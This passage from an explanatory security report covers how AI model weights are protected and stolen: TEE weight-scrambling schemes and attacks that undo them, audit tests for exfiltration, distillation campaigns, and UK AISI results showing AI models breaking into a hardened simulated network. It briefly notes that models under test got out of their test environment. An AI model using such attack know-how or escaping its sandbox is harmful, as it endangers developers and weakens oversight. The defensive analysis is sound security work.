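Later schemes put scrambled weights outside the TEE and keep the secret for unscrambling the results inside it. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 1 and 2, and two columns of weights. Each output is the first input times the top number in a column, plus the second input times the bottom number. Before releasing the layer, the TEE swaps the columns, then multiplies one by 5 and the other by 2.

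| | First column | Second column | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | (3, 1) | (2, 4) | 5 and 10 |
| Scrambled weights | (10, 20) | (6, 2) | 50 and 10 |

The fast processor returns 50 and 10. The TEE divides them by 5 and 2, then swaps them back to get the correct outputs, 5 and 10. The scheme is fast because these steps take far less work than the original multiplication.

Many companies fine-tune a public model, which changes most weights only slightly, so an attacker can use the public model to undo the scrambling. Suppose the columns of the public model are (3.1, 1) and (2, 3.9). In the scrambled column (10, 20), the second number is twice the first, and the only public column with nearly the same ratio is (2, 3.9). The attacker can therefore match the two columns and divide 10 by 2 to find the secret factor of 5. Real columns contain hundreds of numbers or more, so accidental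 matches are very unlikely.

ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme, was meant to prevent this by adding a mask that changes the ratios within each column, and by replacing the mask regularly. But the TEE has to undo the mask with little computation, so the mask can contain only a few secret patterns, repeated in different amounts across all the columns. Replacing the mask helps an attacker, who can record several versions of the same layer, compare them to find the patterns, and subtract them.

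In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach against the weight scrambling from five schemes, including the 2025 designs ArrowCloak and TSQP. They tested four models with up to 1.5 billion weights each. The attacker had the public base model and a set of labelled examples at most 1% the size of the original training set.

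| What the attacker had | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Public model and examples | 63% |
| The same, plus the scrambled weights | About 90% |
| The real weights and examples | 91% |

The scrambling therefore gave almost no protection. Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger version that mixes both the rows and the columns, with similar overhead. It lowered the attacker's average accuracy to the level reached without the scrambled weights. However, they tested it with the same attack without adapting it to the new scheme, so it's too early to rely on this defence.

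The attack would probably be much harder against a model trained from scratch with no related public model. A company that plans to rely on scrambled weights should therefore think carefully before publishing an earlier version of the model.

### How TEESlice avoids the comparison

TEESlice leaves only public weights outside the TEE. According to Huang and colleagues, the developer divides the model into a public backbone and small private slices before training. The slices hold the sensitive part of what the model learns, and the developer trims them until they fit in the TEE. The fast processor does the backbone's heavy multiplications and exchanges encrypted data with the TEE. An attacker learns nothing by comparing the backbone with the public model because the two are the same.

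TEESlice seems much sounder than scrambling, but the developer has to plan for it before training. It also changes the model's accuracy. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the image-recognition model ResNet-18 fell from 95.3% to 93.5% with TEESlice, while AlexNet rose from 82.2% to 84.7%. The TEE and the fast processor also have to exchange data at layer after layer, which slows each answer. TEESlice doesn't suit a company whose entire model is secret, because such a model has no public backbone.

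### Amulet, step by step

Amulet scrambles the weights more thoroughly, so that the entire model can run outside the TEE. The TEE handles only the input and the output:

1. After attestation, the TEE receives the key and decrypts the downloaded model.
2. It multiplies each block of weights on both sides by secret random matrices (grids of numbers), then puts the scrambled model in ordinary memory.
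3. When the user enters a question, the TEE subtracts a fresh random mask from the input and mixes the result with secret matrices.
4. The graphics processor runs the whole model on the scrambled numbers.
5. The TEE unscrambles the result and returns only the final answer, without the model's confidence scores.

An example with single numbers, ignoring the subtracted mask, shows why the answer is still correct. If the input is 4 and the weight is 6, the result should be 24. The TEE picks the secret numbers 5, 2 and 3, then releases the input as 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 and the weight as 6 × 3 ÷ 2 = 9. The graphics processor computes 40 × 9 = 360. The 2s cancel, so the TEE divides by 5 × 3 and gets 24. If there is another layer, the TEE has already divided that layer's weights by 3, so the 3 cancels there in the same way.

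Models also apply other functions between these multiplications. One of them, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, and it gives the wrong result if the numbers are mixed together first. For example, 3 and −2 add up to 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU to each number separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

For this step, Amulet shuffles the numbers instead of mixing them. It multiplies each number by several random positive factors, then shuffles all the results. Positive factors don't change a number's sign, so ReLU still sets the right ones to zero. Further multiplications then restore the mixing. Many language models use GELU, a smoother function that gives the wrong result for multiples. For GELU, one factor has to be exactly 1, and secret matrices pick out the result for that factor.

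### Does Amulet really leak nothing?

Mao and colleagues offer a proof that what the attacker sees contains no information about a layer's weights, no matter how many queries the attacker sends. If the proof is correct, the attacker can learn only from the model's answers, which may still be enough to train an imitation.

The proof treats each layer separately, but the published formulas for language models leak information when an attacker combines two sets of stored weights. These models add the output of each attention block to its input, so both need the same secret mask. Suppose a block contains two weights, 3 and 5. The mask outside the block is 2, and the mask between the weights is 7. Amulet stores the weights as 3 × 7 ÷ 2 = 10.5 and 5 × 2 ÷ 7, or about 1.43. Multiplying the two stored values gives exactly 15, the product of the real weights.

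The masks don't cancel completely with full matrices, but some properties of the product survive, such as the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. Although one such sum is far from enough to rebuild a model, an attacker with a similar public model might use the surviving properties to narrow down the masks. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Amulet, so independent researchers should try the same kind of attack on it before anyone trusts it with a valuable model.

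### What Amulet costs

Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the same graphics processor. For models that fit in the TEE, it is 8 to 9 times faster than running everything there. The stored model grows by 27% to 204% in the image models that Mao and colleagues measured, so the 3 GB model might take up about 4 to 9 GB. The scrambling didn't change any of the models' classifications.

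The TEE also has to prepare new masks for every run, which took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. A device can do this in advance while idle. The language models in the tests only classified sentences, which takes one run. Writing text normally takes one run per token, so a 500-token answer would require about six minutes of preparation if each run needs new masks.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with Intel's SGX and a separate graphics card, and their largest model had about 1.5 billion weights. Amulet may therefore be practical for recognising images on a laptop, but they haven't shown that it works for a chatbot on a phone.

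### Disguising the model and marking it

A company that can't use a TEE can at least make the model harder to find and understand. Huang and colleagues compare several tools for this.

| Tool | What it does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames parts, hides weights and adds misleading layers | About 1% more delay, 20% more memory and 3 to 60 MB added to the app |
| DynaMO | Transforms the weights of paired operations so that only the pair gives correct results | 28% more memory |
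| CustomDLCoder | Turns the model file into program code | The developer has to generate and ship that code |
| MMGuard | Makes the model work only in its own app and checks it for changes | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer, or 449 milliseconds on average |

DynaMO reduced the share of weights that an attack recovered from 98.8% to 52.5%. This hinders attackers, but the phone still has to compute the right answers, so an attacker can study the program while it runs. Researchers broke ModelObfuscator this way. MMGuard's automatic protection worked on 37 of 43 apps, but its checks also run on the customer's phone, where the customer can remove them.

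These tools make sense for a low-value model that would take a thief more time to steal than it's worth. With a more valuable model, one skilled attacker can break the protection once and share the result. Sun and colleagues also point out that a thief can reuse a disguised model without understanding it.

After a theft, a watermark helps the company prove where a copy came from. THEMIS changes selected weights so that the model gives unusual, prearranged answers to certain secret inputs. If a rival's app gives the same answers, the company has evidence that the rival copied its model. The company can run this test by using the app, without seeing the weights of the model inside it.

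THEMIS marked the models in 327 of 403 Android apps (81%). The mark can reduce accuracy by up to 12.8 percentage points when the person adding it has no labelled data, which is a lot for a commercial product. The company has its own training data, so its model should lose less accuracy.

Watermarks can also fail after a theft. Huang and colleagues warn that a thief can convert the model to another format or have the app alter the model's inputs and outputs, which may disturb the secret answers without affecting ordinary use. If every customer gets the same file, the watermark identifies the model's owner but not who leaked it. The company could give each large business customer a differently marked copy, but two customers who compare their copies might find the differences and remove them.

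### Keeping the model on a server

The surest way to prevent customers from copying the weights is to leave the weights on the company's server. The phone sends each question to the server and receives only the answer. The company can also correct or withdraw a faulty model immediately, whereas a copy on a jailbroken phone may keep running for years.

Running a model on a server instead of the user's device can mean longer waits. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) gives typical delays of 100 to 800 milliseconds for a server and 20 to 100 for a local model. It doesn't support these ranges with measurements, and Vinjam has applied for patents on related technology. A large model on a fast server may finish a long answer sooner than a phone can. But a local model can respond quickly without a good connection, which matters for tasks such as tracking a face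 in live video.

Privacy is a stronger argument for running the model on the phone. A server has to receive the user's question, which may include medical details or private photos. The company can process the question in a TEE to keep its staff from reading it, but the user then has to trust that TEE. A model on a server is also unavailable when the user has no connection or the company has an outage. The company has to pay for the server's computing, whereas a local model uses the user's processor and battery.

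Many products can use both on-device and server models. Sun and colleagues found 182 apps that did so in 2020. The company in the example could use the 3 GB model for simple or private requests and, with the user's permission, send difficult ones to the 1 TB model. It should bind the small model's key to each phone's secure hardware, which takes little effort, but still choose a small model whose theft it could tolerate. A model should stay on the server if a stolen copy would ruin the business or help someone attack a hospital.

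## Testing the protections and the copying they do not stop

A company that keeps its model on a server asks customers, insurers and regulators to believe that the weights are safe there. Most of them will see only a statement such as "we encrypt our models and strictly limit access", which a company could make in good faith even if it had forgotten about an unencrypted backup.

### What to ask for

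An outside assessor should start by rewriting the company's security claims to be specific enough to prove false. For example, "We encrypt our models" could become "no readable copy of these weights exists outside the memory of these 20 servers", and "We strictly limit access" could become "only these nine people can obtain the data key or edit the policy that releases it". The company then has to provide the records behind each claim: the inventory of copies, the key policy, three months of logs from the key management system (KMS), and the list of loader programs and firmware versions that the policy accepts.

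Comparing these records can reveal a problem before an attack. If the KMS released the key to 23 machines and the inventory lists 20, the company has to explain the other three. If the policy lets 14 people edit it, the claim about nine people was wrong.

A general security certificate is weaker evidence. It usually covers a defined part of the company, which may be the billing system rather than the training cluster, so the assessor should read the scope first.

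### Four tests

To test whether someone could take the model out, the company creates a dummy file of the same size and format, fills it with random numbers, and stores it under the same access rules. The numbers have to be random because a terabyte of zeros would compress to almost nothing. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account then tries to get the file out in one piece, in a thousand pieces under different names, slowly enough to hide in normal traffic, and through the official export process with only one approver. The staff on duty shouldn't know when the test will happen.

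The result to record is how much data got out before someone stopped it.

| Outbound limit | Stopped after 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After a 60-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 375 GB | Whole file | Whole file |
| 32 Mbit/s | 1.2 GB | 7.2 GB | 864 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 38 MB | 225 MB | 27 GB |

Both sides should agree on the limit beforehand. If the smallest version worth stealing is 250 GB, a reasonable limit is a tenth of that, or 25 GB. On the fast link, the company would exceed this limit and fail even if it responded in five minutes. The company also fails if the transfer goes unnoticed and stops only because of an accidental fault, because a real thief would try again.

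To check that the key management service (KMS) releases data keys only to approved machines, the tester requests one from an ordinary computer, from a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) on a processor the company never registered, and from an approved server running a retired loader. The KMS must refuse all three requests, and each refusal should be reported to a person. The tester also needs to make one request that should succeed, because a broken KMS that refuses everyone would otherwise pass. The test can't cover an attestation forged with a key extracted from a registered chip unless the tester has such a key.

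**Searching for stray plaintext.** The company takes a 64-byte string from each gigabyte of the weights, a thousand strings in all, and searches its disks, snapshots, backups and laptops for them. Because the strings are evenly spaced, the search can find a single stray gigabyte as well as a complete copy. A version stored in another number format contains different bytes, so each format needs its own strings. The search can't recognise a copy that an employee has encrypted privately, so large files that nobody can account for are worth inspecting. To check that the search works, the tester first hides a few pieces of the dummy file. The company fails the test if the search finds any real copy that isn't listed in the inventory, even on a well-protected machine.

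**Restoring an old version.** The tester replaces the current package in storage with a complete earlier release, including its valid signature and wrapped key, and restarts a server. The loader should refuse it. The tester then restores an old backup of the system that stores the minimum version number, a step that is easier to forget. If the old model loads after either step, the company has failed the test. The company should also time a restoration of the current version from backup, because protection that makes the model unrecoverable is also a failure.

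A test that finds a way in is much more informative than one that doesn't. If each attempt to break in had a 26% chance of success, ten attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, so ten failures can't rule out a success rate that high. Ruling out a rate above 3% with the same confidence takes about 100 failed attempts that are really different from each other, and few companies have ever paid for that many serious attempts.

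### What developers have said

The leading developers publish a good deal about how they protect weights, but some statements set targets while others report changes already made. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework recommends "Security Level 2+" against misuse risks. OpenAI's August 2026 account describes changes the company had made after the Hugging Face incident, such as stronger sandboxes and fewer standing privileges.

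Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its strongest model at the time. They included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic aimed them at attackers outside government and did not promise protection against states or sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's statement is the most useful of the three to an assessor because it names testable controls and attackers outside its scope. But all three statements are companies' descriptions of their own work, and none shows how far an outside team would get in a test with a dummy file. Ranking the companies by these statements would mostly measure how willing they are to describe their security in writing.

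The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, the top security level. This is the nearest thing to an outside assessment, but it is general and includes no test results for individual companies. The task force, which is behind the draft SL5 standard, should be well informed because it works with decision-makers from AI companies, but it also exists to promote SL5.

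### What the EU and the White House ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must first name the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outside groups.

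For weights that the developer hasn't published, the code then lists measures:

- a secure register of every device and place that holds a copy
- controls and alerts against copying to unmanaged devices
- encryption in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security
- decryption only into temporary memory, for legitimate use
- confidential computing with attested hardware, where appropriate
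- restricted physical access and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

A developer can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. This is sensible because companies build their systems so differently, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The code also calls for outside security reviews and simulated attacks as appropriate. Still, the list is specific enough to audit. The code's register is the same as the inventory, and three of the four tests above would produce direct evidence of whether a developer follows the list.

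The White House timetable is vaguer about weights. On 3 December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates for commitments they had signed in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They are also to announce by then a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

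The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They concern what models do, and the published wording doesn't mention theft of weights. The two subjects overlap, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox might reach weight files. But an auditor could do everything the pledges require without checking who can edit the encryption-key policy. A company that wants credit for protecting its weights should include that protection in the auditor's contract and publish the audit's scope along with the result.

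Government review can give thieves another place to look for a model's weights. Fortune (2026) describes an unpublished US framework for voluntary testing, under which submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during a 30-day review. If a review involves a separate copy of the weights, that copy belongs in the inventory with a deletion date.

### A hardened network for $168

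In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. This result changes how much any of these assurances can be relied on.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows domains for corporate work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for the attacker to find, but this one did not. It took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,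 2026).

Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator, which would give it control of the domain's Windows systems.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
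| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses about the hardened services with experiments and built their own tools. As recently as April, the best result was on a much easier network, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

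*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router also let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip taking over a machine exposed to the outside.

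That last point matters a lot for anyone who relies on separate zones, because those zones are meant to stop an attacker getting from the outside to the inside. The lack of defenders matters too, because a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run, and the logs would presumably have contained plenty of failed experiments. The models also didn't have to steal anything large. An attacker with an administrator's password hash would still have to get past a KMS, two-person approval and a slow outbound link to steal a 1 TB model.

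However, AISI gave the models only the objective, and it notes that better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve the results. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, found the same jump in ability in another outside test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards make the public versions harder to misuse. In its own tests with manipulative requests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden ones, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, but a 15-hour attack needs many requests, which gives account monitoring many chances to detect it. A thief running stolen weights doesn't face these safeguards, so a stolen model with these skills could help someone steal the next one.

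### Levels that assume skill is scarce

RAND's budget figures for its classes of attacker indicate how dangerous each class is only as long as attackers have to spend that money on skilled people. At AISI's median price per run, an amateur in the lowest class, with $1,000, can buy five runs against a hardened network, and a professional in the second class, with $10,000, can buy 59.

A company can no longer argue that an attack is unlikely because it would take a rare expert three weeks. Some protections depend on that argument, even though nobody has written it down, such as a complicated internal network, an obscure in-house protocol or a known flaw that seems too awkward to exploit. This does not mean that amateurs can now do what state hacking groups do, because amateurs would need a model without safeguards, and Zero Energy had nobody defending it.

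Other protections depend much less on the attacker's skill. Copying the model out over a 1 Mbit/s link takes 93 days, whoever does it. A second person still has to approve the export, and someone still has to enter the server room to fit an interposer. An offline KMS can't answer requests. It would make sense to describe a security level by what an attacker must obtain, and to treat the budget figures as historical.

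AI attackers that are cheap to run also make testing cheap. A hundred runs at $168 each cost $16,800, which a small company can afford, and a hundred is close to the number of attempts a meaningful test needs. Runs of the same model probably share blind spots, so they are worth less than a hundred independent attempts. The company should also run them against a replica of its network with a dummy file, because in July models under test got out of their test environment.

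### Copying a model through its answers

All of these tests concern files and keys. A rival can copy much of a model's ability without access to either, by asking the model questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is a standard way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

The rival sends, say, a million programming tasks to the developer's service. It discards the answers that don't work and trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining ones token by token. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable, because a student trained on 500 tokens of working for a maths problem can learn the method rather than just the final answer, "42".

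The amounts of data involved are small. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google cited an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 16 billion tokens, or 64 GB of text. A service that sends out a million tokens a second produces that much in under four and a half hours. At the running cost RAND cited, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, generating the answers would have cost under $80,000.

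An outbound cap can't stop distillation, because the data leave as ordinary answers to what look like ordinary customers. Encryption and TEEs don't stop it either. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign groups "cracking into" US networks to extract models, which confuses network intrusion with distillation, where the person copying the model logs in with an account.

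The result isn't a copy of the original either. The White House memo behind that story, from April 2026, acknowledged that the copies lack the full capabilities of the US models. The student model learns only what the questions bring out. It also needs its own chips, weights and training run, whereas a stolen model file works on the first day.

### The accusation of September 2026

The most detailed public accusation came from three US agencies in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how they develop models.

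The advisory describes how they avoided detection. They reached the models through the models' developers, through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who the customer is. They used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a model's developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. They also checked the answers for signs that the model's developer was deliberately making them worse.

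The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither model existed when R1 came out in early 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original R1, though the agencies may have meant later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These errors make the advisory a less reliable record of who copied what, but its general claim agrees with what Anthropic and Google had separately reported.

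China's government rejected the US distillation advisory within days. Its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But most of the ministry's argument defends distillation, which it describes as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also says that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The foreign ministry's reply, reported in Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026), was shorter and angrier.

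The two governments partly disagree about whether training a model on answers you paid for is theft, a question that no measurement can settle. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale, the false identities and the broken terms of use.

### Can answers reveal the exact weights?

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour. Recovering the weights themselves from the model's answers is much harder, although it's easy for a tiny model. For example, if the output is the first input times one weight plus the second input times another, an attacker can send 1 and 0 to get the first weight, then 0 and 1 to get the second. Large models have many layers with other functions in between, and nobody has published a practical way to work back through all of them.

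The last layer is more exposed. It turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. Suppose a model has one internal number and three tokens, with weights 2, 3 and 5. If the internal number is 2, the scores are 4, 6 and 10, and if it is 3, they are 6, 9 and 15. The scores always have the ratio 2:3:5, so an attacker can work out the weights up to a common factor without seeing the internal number.

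Carlini and colleagues used the same principle in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the last layer of two small, older OpenAI models for less than $20. They relied on detailed information about token scores that the service gave out. OpenAI and Google restricted this information after the researchers reported the problem.

In a model with 100,000 possible tokens and 10,000 internal numbers, the last layer has a billion weights. That is 0.1% of the example model, and it's useless without the rest.

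One token chosen from 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, so 16 billion tokens of plain text can carry at most about 33 GB, which is too little to reconstruct an arbitrary terabyte of data. A developer should still not give out full token scores, because they carry far more information than the text and also help with distillation.

### How well the defences against distillation work

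The agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious use, subtly change the answers they send to suspected distillers, and share information with each other. The signs of suspicious use they suggest looking for are new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and subscriptions with far more usage than their price suggests.

Anthropic's figures show why detection is hard. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 667 per account. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, fewer than many honest customers send. The accounts look suspicious only when viewed together, for instance because their questions are related or their payment cards are linked. This is the best argument for sharing information, because a group that spreads its requests over four developers and two resellers may look harmless to each of them.

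Changing the answers given to suspicious accounts is riskier. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 24,000 of them belonging to distillers, and its detector catches 99% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It would flag nearly 24,000 distillers and about 100,000 honest customers, so about four in five of the people getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong. Some of them might be using the model for medical or engineering work. The agencies report that distillers check the quality of the answers they receive, so distillers may notice the change before honest customers do. It seems better to slow down a suspicious account or question its owner than to secretly give it worse answers.

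Hiding the model's reasoning withholds the best material for training a copy, but a distiller can ask the model to explain its steps in the answer. Identity checks make it more expensive to open 24,000 accounts, but they also annoy real customers. The most reliable defence is to keep the strongest model for internal use, which means giving up the income from it.

There is little public evidence on how well any of this works. The published numbers count the accounts that developers found, and nobody knows how many they missed. With the developer's consent, an outside tester could measure the detection rate by opening 100 accounts through resellers, sending 667 related questions from each, and counting how many of the accounts the developer notices.

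### Know-how that leaves with the staff

A rival can also learn how to build the model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. On that trend, a company that is a year behind and obtains the leader's methods could do a $100 million training run for roughly $35 million.

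An attacker can get such methods without breaking into anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for know-how to leak, and their specialists rated approaches through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference or over dinner. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them, so strong protection for methods has to include suitable protection for the weights.

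The main defence is compartmentalisation: giving each person and system only the knowledge they need. If a new training method has three essential parts and a different team holds each one, a recruiter has to win over three people to get the whole method, and a stolen laptop exposes only one part. The first two of RAND's levels for protecting know-how require little more than ordinary good practice. The third adds formal document classification, divided networks and a programme against insider threats. Frontier companies can probably start on it now.

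At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated, shielded rooms after government-style vetting, with limits on their travel and on whom they talk to. RAND expects this to hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights does, because everyone uses know-how in their daily work, while not everyone handles a weight file. These levels rest on expert judgement and are much harder to test than a key policy, since no one can plant a dummy idea among 200 researchers and measure how fast it leaks. Compartments also keep colleagues from spotting each other's mistakes. Researchers who find that intolerable can resign and take what they remember to a competitor.
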